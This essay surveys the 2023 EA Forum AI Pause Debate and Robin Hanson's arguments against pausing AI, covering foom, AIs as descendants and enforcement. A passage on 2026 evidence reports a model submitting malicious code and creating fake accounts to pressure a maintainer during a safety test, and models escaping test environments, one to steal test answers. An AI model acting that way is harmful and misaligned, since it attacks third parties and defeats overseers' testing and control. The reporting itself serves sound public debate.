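# Robin Hanson, Zvi Mowshowitz and the 2023 AI Pause Debate

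## Did Hanson and Mowshowitz take part in the 2023 AI Pause Debate?

The AI Pause Debate was a series of essays about whether people who worry about artificial intelligence should push for a halt to its development. It ran in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. No essay in the series has been found under the name of the economist Robin Hanson. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the debate briefly, from outside the series. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote the closing summary.

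Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He did early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has long argued against the view that AI is dangerous enough to stop.

Mowshowitz had ample room on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, for any opinion he had about the debate. Since early 2023, the blog has carried a very long roundup of AI news nearly every week. In *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about the end of September 2023, the host Nathan Labenz mentions having an early copy of Mowshowitz's "next 50 page blog post".

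### The letter behind the debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled Pause Giant AI Experiments. It asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. About 30,000 people signed, according to the introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week* (2023), the Forum's official collection of the essays, and the signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The introduction's author, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, did not expect the letter to work, but thought it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

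Some people who shared the letter's worries criticized it. Mowshowitz published an analysis of the letter, which led to a podcast interview, *Should we halt progress in AI?*. The host's notes include the complaint that the letter conflated near-term disruption, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, with the longer-term threat from AI systems whose goals are not the ones people meant to give them. According to the notes, this was a deliberate choice to attract more signatures.

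Scott Alexander (2023) was blunter in *Pause For Thought*, calling the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". Many of the people in the EA Forum debate had signed it, but according to Alexander, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause it asked for. People had signed to show support for one or another of the stronger or cleverer positions that the letter compromised between.

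West announced the debate on 8 September 2023. It was loosely based on Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes a lead essay followed by other writers' responses. The planned series would open with three essays on 16 September and add one each day, and the participants would comment on one another's work. Other Forum users could join in by posting under the same tag. West did not expect the participants to agree by the end, but hoped the debate would clarify the policy options and what could make each one helpful or harmful.

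### What the participants meant by a pause

The participants did not all mean the same thing by a "pause", and a good part of the argument came from that. They shared the idea of a government-ordered halt to training AI models above some level of computing power, which some writers call a "moratorium". Alexander found a fair amount of agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban "frontier" models, for instance those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Smaller models could go ahead, or would at most need approval from a regulator something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Governments would track high-performance chips to police their own companies, and would press countries outside the agreement by refusing to sell them such chips and by using the usual tools of treaty diplomacy.

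The disagreement was over when such a halt should begin and what should end it. Alexander sorted the positions into five:

- A *simple pause* is the letter's request, a fixed number of months starting now.
- A *surgical pause* waits until just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leading developers' head start over their rivals. The point is to give research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, the most time when it is most useful.
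- A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have built an agency able to inspect new models.
- A *total stop* is for people who expect dangerous AI to fool the inspectors, or to be dangerous even on the inspectors' own computers.
- *No pause* leaves progress at its current rate.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told Alexander by email that this scheme borrowed too much from the opponents. Elmore said that people campaigning for a pause mostly want a long one, because alignment research might succeed or good regulation might arrive in that time, and if alignment turns out to be impossible, at least nobody will have died from misaligned AI in the meantime. This position spans three of Alexander's five categories.

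The same problem arose in the comments on the most contested essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which the researcher David Manheim said attacked a "giant straw man". Manheim said the essay treated a pause as a temporary measure by some countries, while supporters of a pause wanted a stop-gap on the way to stronger international rules. The person who replied could not see the difference. Manheim was more annoyed because the essay's author had had the other two opening essays, which explained the point, for a week before publication. At the end of the series, Manheim said the biggest surprise had been the misleading vocabulary, and that many opponents were against something supporters had not proposed.

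An indefinite pause was a separate worry, and one participant wrote a whole essay about it. Such a pause either has no end date or governments keep extending it until it works as a ban.

### Who wrote what

West's announcement listed eleven people, taking part as individuals and not for their employers. Nine of them have an essay under the debate's tag.

Four contributors favoured stopping or heavily restricting frontier development. Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, opened with *What's in a Pause?*, which set out how an international pause might work. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy published *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* the same day. Alexander counts both as versions of the regulatory pause. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) broadly agreed with Manheim, above all that the world needs a pause on large training runs and should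 get it through a multilateral agreement. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Alexander classes the essay as total stop. Elmore's *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* called for activists to take the case to voters through protests and campaigns. Elmore had begun leading protests outside a Meta office in San Francisco.

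Two contributors mainly opposed a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a working global pause is unlikely and would do more harm than good if it happened. Belrose was at EleutherAI, a group that builds and publishes open AI models. Matthew Barnett of the forecasting group Epoch AI opposed an indefinite pause in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* but was undecided about a short one.

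The remaining three are harder to classify. *How to think about slowing AI*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts, discusses the technical conditions that make a pause better or worse. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for conditional pauses that would begin when the danger is closer. Quintin Pope of Oregon State University mainly feared that AI would concentrate power, and judged regulation by whether it would make that worse.

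Most of the disagreement in the debate was among people who took existential risk seriously and differed over the remedy. Alexander introduced the whole group as people who thought AI was dangerous, perhaps enough to destroy the world, but that seems slightly too broad. Manheim reported being very surprised that the claim that AI might pose serious risks at all met opposition from people who thought AI systems would be aligned by default. Hanson's case against pausing starts with doubts about the risk itself.

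The event included little debate. "Most people posted their manifesto and went home," Alexander wrote. The exception was the comment section under Belrose's essay, which drew 167 comments.

### Where Hanson's name would be

Hanson's name does not appear in West's list of eleven, in Alexander's summary, or in the list of posts on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page, which gathers everything filed under that tag. Alexander's summary covers all nine participants who published, along with several people who were not on West's list but argued in the comments. It closes with emailed replies from Stein-Perlman, Elmore and Barnett.

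The schedule gives some further evidence that Hanson wrote no essay for the official programme. West expected to finish on 24 September, which fits eleven writers, with three essays on the 16th and one a day after that. By the dates on the EA Forum, essays by the announced participants fill every day of that schedule except the 22nd and the 23rd (the anonymous researcher's is dated an hour into the 25th in universal time, which was still the evening of the 24th in America). The two empty days match the two announced participants who have no essay under the tag, Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and an anonymous professor. Their essays probably never appeared. On the 22nd Manheim posted a second piece, *How could a moratorium fail?*, and on the 23rd Aaron Scher, who was not on West's list, argued that getting dangerous AI later is not obviously better. It is unclear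 whether West arranged either as a replacement, but the two missing essays would explain both gaps without a missing essay by Hanson.

None of this is proof. West drew up the list more than a week before the first essay, and the plans may have changed. Two of the eleven were anonymous, and nothing connects either to a particular person. There is no essay by the professor under the tag to attribute to anyone.

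The tag is also a loose collection. Alexander mentions unofficial late posts that the summary does not cover, and they kept arriving through October. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added one on the 27th. The page also lists a protest in Melbourne from January 2025. It shows exactly thirty posts, so the list may well be cut off there. At least one late essay is missing from it. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023), posted on 23 October, appears in a January 2024 copy of the tag page but not in the newer one. A late post by Hanson could also have dropped off the list. Hanson could also have commented under somebody else's essay, which a list of posts would not show.

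It is fairly safe to say that Hanson was not one of the debate's official essayists, but less certain that he never wrote about it on the Forum.

### What Mowshowitz wrote about it

Mowshowitz was not on West's list either, and has no post under the tag. He did mention the debate at least twice in his weekly roundups.

Mowshowitz first discussed an essay from the debate within days of its opening. Tyler Cowen, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, had linked to Belrose's essay, and Mowshowitz responded to it as the latest in a line of arguments against pausing that Cowen had shared, without mentioning the series it belonged to. Mowshowitz sided with the commenters who thought the essay read like advocacy, using every available argument with little attempt at balance, and pointed readers to Manheim's complaint about the straw man. Mowshowitz also saw a disagreement about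 alignment underneath the practical objections. Belrose thought alignment was going well, and Mowshowitz thought this optimism rested on a basic misunderstanding of the problem.

Mowshowitz also disputed the premise that safety researchers need the very newest models to do good work. He argued that if today's best model is necessary for that work, it is unlikely to be sufficient, because the methods have to hold for far more capable models later. If it is sufficient, it is unlikely to be necessary, since a slightly weaker model would probably have done. Even if it is both now, he questioned why it would still be both in a few months. The argument does not show that newer models are useless to researchers, and Mowshowitz did not say that they are, but it challenges the objection that a pause would stall safety research by cutting off the supply of new models.

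The second mention, in early October, was little more than a link to Alexander's summary. Mowshowitz remarked, much as Alexander had, that the event looked more like a set of manifestos than a debate, and added that the roundups had probably covered all of it already.

The same roundup discusses Pope at much greater length, but it covers a different essay from the one Pope wrote for the debate. This other essay had just won a prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which Mowshowitz had also entered without winning anything. Mowshowitz posted a separate response to the essay.

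## Why does Hanson think AI is not dangerous enough to stop?

Hanson thinks AI belongs with the other big changes of the last few centuries, and that their history gives no good reason to stop it. He says this most directly in *This Time Is Always Different*, a short post that was on Overcoming Bias by mid-July 2026. His view rests on two older positions. He thinks AIs will be humanity's descendants, not its rivals, and he has argued since 2008 that no single AI system is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

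### The record of past changes

Big changes have come much faster in the last few centuries than before, and Hanson thinks most of them were unprecedented by some measure. He adds that most "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe from AI, welcomed some of the earlier changes and justify their new wariness with scenarios in which huge losses seem possible. Hanson thinks each big change probably did carry a risk of huge losses, so he does not dismiss these scenarios.

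Hanson bases his judgment on what happened when people blocked earlier changes. Opponents have often blocked a change in some large region for a time, and he says this went quite badly for the region on average. Before he would resist AI, he wants concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad compared with that record. This is a reference class argument, in which one uses a set of past cases to estimate how a new case will turn out. The burden of proof is on anyone who says the new case does not belong in the set.

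Hanson lists no cases in the post and gives no count behind "on average". This is a real weakness, because his conclusion depends mostly on which cases he includes. An EA Forum essay, *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique*, shows how broad the selection can be. It concedes that extinction is a new kind of risk but still groups it with earlier upheavals, arguing that every major technology has ended the world as people then knew it and replaced it with another. However, people survived those upheavals and could build a new way of life, which would be impossible after extinction.

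There is also a survivorship problem. If ten past changes had each carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have survived all ten about 60% of the time. The survivors would see no extinctions in their past, just as they would if the chance had been 0.1% each time. The absence of past extinctions is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk was. The problem is smaller for lesser disasters, which leave witnesses, and Hanson could fairly ask why we don't see more near misses. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and debated Hanson in July 2024, would point to nuclear weapons. In the comments on his write-up, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira gave pure luck half the credit for avoiding a nuclear collapse.

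In the same post, Hanson says he now sees the world as going bad from too many big cultural changes, along with the other changes that induced them. He does not conclude that people should block changes, because he sees little prospect of slowing change overall and little point in stopping a few changes at random. That is a reasonable practical point, but it leaves him defending AI by comparing it with changes that, by his own account, have done a good deal of harm.

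### What is supposed to be different about AI

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* called the question of how special AI is, compared with other technologies, the crux of the entire disagreement. Hanson lists ten differences that people cite, and his answers vary:

- He denies that AIs are a "new alien species", that they will merge into a single agent, and that their effects are beyond forecasting.
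- He treats job losses as a real problem and says we should set up insurance against them.
- He does not dispute that AIs may have more intelligence and power, that they might lie, that this change may be faster and affect more parts of society, or that it involves new brain architectures and no DNA. He just does not see why any of this takes AI out of the class of big changes.

He would also use legal liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios.

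Hanson seems to give too little weight to intelligence and lying. Earlier changes turned out tolerably in part because people could see problems, such as railway accidents, and fix them. A system that is smarter than its overseers and willing to deceive them might hide its problems, and then people couldn't correct them in the usual way.

Hanson gave an earlier answer about intelligence in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He had read an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as claiming that agency problems, the ordinary difficulty of getting someone who works for you to act in your interest, get worse when the agent is very smart. Hanson replied that the research on agency problems does not show this. (Christiano answered that this had not been his argument.) But the research on agency problems is about people, whose employers can usually sue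 or dismiss them, so it is weak evidence about agents far more capable than anyone who might supervise them.

The economist Charles Jones, on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, gives a different reason for setting AI apart. He explains in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article, that past technologies replaced physical tasks or a few narrow mental ones, and so made human intelligence more valuable. A machine that could do every human task at no more than the human cost would not have this effect. This is the kind of concrete reason Hanson asks for, and he accepts much of it. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from February 2026, he expects that once AIs can replace almost all human labour, wages will fall to what it costs to run an AI, well below what a human needs to live on. He thinks this would eventually have happened without AI, and regards it as a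 risk to insure against. Jones's argument is about what happens to workers, though, and does not by itself show that AI would kill anyone.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson denies that AIs are alien because he thinks they are our descendants. His view involves a factual claim and a moral one, and a reader can accept either without the other.

Hanson thinks AIs will probably not kill us. People make them by distilling the behaviour and ideals found in human texts, so he argues that they are inheriting human cultural values, including some respect for ancestors, if not obedience. He grants that AIs, which he sees as our descendants, might kill us, but thinks this is "hardly something to expect".

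Hanson had argued against the opposite view in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his September 2025 response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has been his main opponent on AI since 2008. Hanson paraphrases the book as arguing that training a mind tells you little about what it will want outside the training conditions. On this argument, just as nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like sucralose, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they could want would lead them to do so.

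Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it applies to any future creatures shaped by selection or training, including humans. If we divide them into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what the big group will want. By the same reasoning, it will kill the small one, and we would have to prevent almost any changed descendants from existing. He also doubts that past training predicts nothing, and that people can influence an AI only early on. There might instead be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

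An unsigned comment under the post has a good answer to the charge of proving too much. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but engineers who know what they are doing can change the blueprint safely. On this view, human values can survive a lot of change if people who hold them deliberately build them into whatever comes next, and the danger is in building minds without knowing how to do that. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary human value change as minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. If he is right about how much culture can change people, his comparison between AIs and human descendants becomes more plausible.

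Evidence from 2026 complicates the idea that AIs inherit our values by learning from our texts. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. So the model could state the human value and still act against it. Gwern (2026), in *July 2026 News*, briefly lists two more cases, in which internal OpenAI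 models hacked their way out of the environments they were running in, one of them to steal the answers to a hacking test.

None of these models was trying to kill anyone, and Hanson never promised obedience. Newer Claude models also attacked less in the institute's replays, which looks like the gradual correction he expects. But they more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The results do weaken the inference that AIs will respect us because they were trained on our texts.

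Hanson's moral claim is that we should accept descendants who differ from us and prevail. He says in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have consistently grown more capable than their living ancestors, changed their values even when the ancestors disapproved, and won most conflicts with them. Ancestors have still typically sacrificed a great deal to help their descendants prosper. He expects the same with AIs, and warns that preventing it would require ancestors to gain unprecedented powers over descendants. He has long held a similar view, and the LessWrong post *Value Deathism* quotes him as calling it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours.

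Hanson also suspects that people who fear AI are prejudiced against it and treat it as a hostile out-group. Joe Carlsmith examines this accusation in his 2024 essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* and quotes Hanson as saying that the tendency to "other" AIs is his best single explanation of why opinions differ. Carlsmith takes the underlying worry about wanting too much control seriously. Hanson was still making his point in September 2026, in a post called *Don't Other AIs*.

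One can reject the moral claim without expecting violence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of the future under advanced AI leave little room for human self-determination. She describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently, and who thought this much better than everyone dying. Calling AIs our "descendants" does not settle whether that would be acceptable. Parents who let their children overtake them usually share most of their children's values and way of life, and do not expect to lose all say over their own lives.

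### The argument over foom

Foom is a very fast rise of one AI system to overwhelming power through self-improvement. If foom is likely, the reference class argument fails, because no past change involved one small project overrunning the world before anyone could react. Hanson said in 2019 that, assuming foom, the case for working on the problem early was perfectly plausible. He gave foom a nonzero probability but thought many people overestimated it.

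In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that claims it is about to burst out and dominate most industries, and to consider what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the order of inventing animal brains or human brains. He thought the right comparison was with a handful of events much rarer than the firms and tools Hanson was asking about, and the two have disagreed about this ever since.

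Hanson explained his doubts in a 2023 podcast with the writer Richard Hanania. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he described foom as a series of events that history gives no reason to expect. In this scenario, a venture that the world has barely noticed grows so fast that it takes over before anybody can oppose it. Its priorities change radically as it grows, and it then imposes the new ones on everybody. He also pointed out that an ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, far more capable than any one person and able to improve itself, though only slowly. Investors put money wherever improvement is cheapest, until a dollar earns about the same everywhere. If intelligence were a major exception, a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies would outperform other funds, and he says it would not.

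That last argument is about the differences in intelligence that investors can pay for today, which all fall within the human range. It is weaker evidence about a kind of worker that nobody has been able to pay for before.

His 2019 case was that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that only a modest share of it comes in a few big jumps. In any academic field, a few papers get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was something of a jump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of progress in computing.

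Shapira wanted the 2024 debate to follow up the one from 2008, and afterwards wrote out objections he had not managed to make on the spot:

- Hanson explains growth by how quickly people find innovations and, even more, by how quickly these spread. Inside one giant AI, Shapira says, spreading would take less than a millisecond.
- Hanson treats culture as a force as basic as brains, since humans had brains for half a million years before progress became rapid. Shapira calls culture "multiple brains passing notes". Apes with better brains would get better culture, he thinks, but ape culture without better brains makes no economic progress.
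- Hanson says that small parts of the world find it hard to grow faster than the whole. Shapira replies that apes and horses are part of the world too, and did not grow along with the human economy.
- Hanson extrapolates from trends. Shapira says there will be no data on foom until it is happening, by which time it may be too late, so one has to reason about the mechanism.

The point about horses seems the best of these. The parts of an economy grow together only as long as they are useful to one another, and Hanson expects human labour to stop being worth a living wage. The point about spreading is weaker, because it assumes one giant AI, which is what the two disagree about. Hanson expects many AIs that limit one another. A commenter on Shapira's write-up did not find this reassuring, since tens of millions of people coordinate well enough to form a state.

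Jones gives some support to Hanson's side. In his model, tasks depend on one another, so those still done by people hold back the whole economy, however good machines get at the rest. This slows AI's effects but doesn't cancel them. If AI eventually automates nearly all of those tasks, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% for income per person in the US over the past 150 years.

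Hanson expects that after human-level AI arrives, the economy will double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. At one doubling every two months, the figure Shapira gives for his main scenario, the economy would grow 64-fold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect very rapid change but disagree about whether the whole economy will speed up or one system will far outpace it.

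This makes it odd for Hanson to treat speed as irrelevant, since courts and insurers would have very little time to work in a year like that. In 2025 he wrote that he was not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that the "key creatures" experience. If the key creatures are AIs, they may have plenty of time, but humans would still have only the year.

### Risk estimates and timelines

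According to Hanania, Hanson put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, gives the same figure for Hanson's overall probability of doom in 2024, and about 50% for his own. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, also estimates about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone.

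Hanania also reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and the earth's rulers to be quite unlike us. Many people would call that a catastrophe, or at least a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hanson mostly regards it as what descendants do, so some of the gap between his 1% and the 50% estimate may be a disagreement about values.

Hanson's timelines moved little between 2019 and 2024. In the 2019 interview he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated piece that treats the image generator DALL-E as news, he gave a median of roughly 2150, was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. In a 2023 statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he put the economic transition sometime in the next few centuries, if past trends continue.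 Shapira's 2024 summary of his view was that it could take a hundred years.

The chance that AI arrives in a given year also depends on how lumpy progress is. If AI could arrive in one jump at any moment, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance would be about 0.5% every year, which Hanson agreed was high enough to act on. If it takes a great many small steps, it will arrive fairly close to the average date, and the chance for next year is close to zero as long as that date is still far away. In 2019 Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers for that condition, saying they pretty uniformly thought human-level AI was not close. He no longer has that support, because by November 2026 Teslo was reporting that many circles in San Francisco discussed AI systems that build their own successors as perhaps a few months off.

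Hanson prefers to watch how much of the world's income goes to AI, and whether AI is taking most jobs. Shapira objected that this misses AI's growing ability, citing self-driving cars that could already handle San Francisco but had displaced few drivers. The warning from Hanson's measures could come late because, in Jones's model, total output can rise slowly even while AI becomes very capable at some tasks, as long as people still have to do others.

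Hanson gives no date for human-level AI in either of the 2026 posts. One reader took *This Time Is Always Different* as a sign that he no longer thought such systems were decades or centuries away, but he does not say so in the post. In February he had written that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of future AI. He could make his reference class argument just as well if human-level AI were due next year.

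## Why does Hanson think a pause would do harm?

Hanson gives three objections to a pause near the end of the 2026 post in which he compares AI with past changes. He expects that officials with the power to hold AI back until it looked safe would hold it back permanently. He finds the powers they would need for a global pause "scary huge". He also thinks people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. Writers in the 2023 debate made versions of all three objections, usually at more length, and other participants answered them.

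### Would a pause end?

Hanson says that blocked changes have sometimes gone ahead later because outside forces unblocked them. But he has not seen a committee that had the power to hold back a change until it seemed good and then allowed it. Such committees have typically kept blocking.

He gives no examples, but Barnett gives several in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett separates brief moratoriums from those that became lasting bans. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was brief. A group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until they knew more about the risks. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health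 issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years.

This is close to what Hanson says he has not seen. He could answer that the biologists were pausing their own work and wanted to get back to it. Officials would decide whether to lift a government pause on AI, and they would gain little from lifting it but take the blame for a disaster.

Barnett's list of lasting bans includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the US followed, and the treaty left underground tests legal. The case shows that a ban can last for sixty years, but it is a poor example of a temporary halt becoming permanent, and few people think the world lost much from the ban.

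German nuclear power is a better example for Hanson's argument. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to give up nuclear power altogether. The last reactors closed in 2023. Barnett adds that building nuclear plants is legal in the US, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

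The US Food and Drug Administration is the clearest counterexample. It keeps each new drug off the market until it has seen good enough evidence, and it approves dozens a year. Alexander complains in *Pause For Thought* that this is too few, and that the delays kill hundreds of thousands of people. Hanson would have a stronger argument if he said that such bodies are much too slow. But Alexander thinks that people who expect AI to destroy the world should perhaps accept a regulator as obstructive as San Francisco's housing authorities.

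Barnett also expects trouble with AI in particular because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. The main worry is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies required to prove safety first might fail for decades. A long pause would also become harder to lift because unused computing power would build up, a problem known as compute overhang, and allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. Officials who saw the jump coming might prefer to extend the pause. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

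Manheim replied that open-ended restrictions were the aim. Under his plan, regulators would sort models into those they ban, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy. They would relax the rules for a type of system once safety experts agreed that it was safe enough. Countries would immediately pass laws banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Manheim thought it foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button just because we might not need the extra time.

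However, Manheim also wanted permanent restrictions on any type of system that is not "pretty rigorously provably safe". Barnett expects nobody to meet that standard for a very long time, so the reply does not solve the problem. By the end of the debate, Manheim was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but still did not believe that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was pointless.

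A small test came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national, and Anthropic cut off all its customers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In under three weeks, officials had blocked an AI system and then allowed it once they were more satisfied with it. But they had stopped the distribution of finished models, not the training of new ones, and a company with paying customers had a strong reason to push for a quick end.

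Members of Congress have since proposed more lasting measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hanson's objection is stronger here than in the Fable case, because a regulator that must approve a model can block it by not deciding, unless the law sets a deadline.

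### The powers a pause would need

Hanson spends one sentence on the powers behind a global pause. He was milder in Quillette in April 2023, when he discussed the fear that change in general might take civilization somewhere bad. He said that creating central powers to control change worldwide might be worth considering, though he did not think AI was the fundamental problem.

Barnett gives the argument that Hanson leaves out. A country that broke a global pause could become enormously rich, and governments have not even got rid of tax havens, where the gains from not cooperating are much smaller. Breaking the pause would also keep getting cheaper. Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so even if an international ban on hardware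 raised it tenfold, it could return to its old level within a decade.

Better algorithms would cut the cost further. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years. Researchers find many of these improvements through small experiments and share them in papers, so governments would have to police research and speech worldwide to stop them. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

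Belrose relied on this to argue that even a global pause that worked would do harm, because the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe.

Alexander thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, as with the Kyoto agreement on global warming. Ordinary people might support a ban on frontier AI, but Alexander expected them to stop once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. Manheim said that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Manheim's examples were the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The CFC ban is a loose parallel, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while a country that gave up advanced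 AI would have no obvious substitute.

Alexander and Manheim are probably right that a pause is more likely to collapse than to become permanent. This also makes it hard to hold Hanson's first two objections at full strength together. If a pause needs frightening powers to survive, it will probably collapse without them, and officials will not have blocked AI for good.

Alexander saw one way for a pause to last without a police state. California has stopped most house-building just by making it difficult, which he thought would have surprised people a hundred years ago. Barnett replied by email that a ban on AI cannot have exceptions, since banning it in the US is no use if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Alexander still said "maybe" to the idea that regulation could slow chips and algorithms so much that AI never becomes cheap enough to escape control. That outcome would fit Hanson's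 first objection without needing the second.

In the Fable case, the government needed no new law because it used export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described their use as an escalation. The order covered foreign nationals living in the US, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Fortune reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a different standard from safety for everybody. This gives Hanson some reason to worry about official discretion. The case is weaker evidence about a global pause, because the government was dealing with one American company that complied at once.

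### What people would learn during a pause

Hanson's third objection grew out of an older argument about timing. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and would have more resources if they saved them. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it would have been crazy for them to build a field of research so long before anyone could use it.

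In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), Hanson added that people have usually needed to know in detail how a system works before they could control it. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a firm or an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its resources, but human managers and generals sometimes seize control too, and he thought the usual defences against such takeovers were mostly good enough.

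Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, applied this to calls to slow AI down until researchers could control it. He feared that rules meant to slow progress would stop it, as he thought had happened with nuclear power. By May he was arguing in Reason magazine that it was too early to regulate AI. Ronald Bailey quoted him approvingly in the same magazine two months later. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) gives Hanson's view that future AIs may fail in new ways, and that it makes little sense to design controls before we know much about those failures.

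Hanson began by arguing against early safety work and ended by arguing against stopping development. The two positions are consistent if safety researchers need experience with real systems, which they can get only if somebody builds them. But his early argument relied on AI being very far away. In March 2023 he still wanted development to go on as before, with more effort on control once people could see "concrete serious control problems". In 2026, AI models attacked a real software project and broke out of their test environments, and these incidents look like such problems. By his own rule, the time for serious work on control seems to have come, though he could accept that and still oppose a pause.

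Belrose, who works in the field, made the same argument. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to see what it does, correct it and try again. A pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose compared this to the years before GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent much of their time on theories that Belrose considered mostly unproductive.

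Manheim had already said that no ban would stop academic research on existing models. Alexander reported that the few alignment researchers he had asked "still have their hands full with GPT-4", and wanted to see a proper survey. This is weak evidence, but the answer makes sense for a short pause, because researchers lose little while they still have more to learn from existing models.

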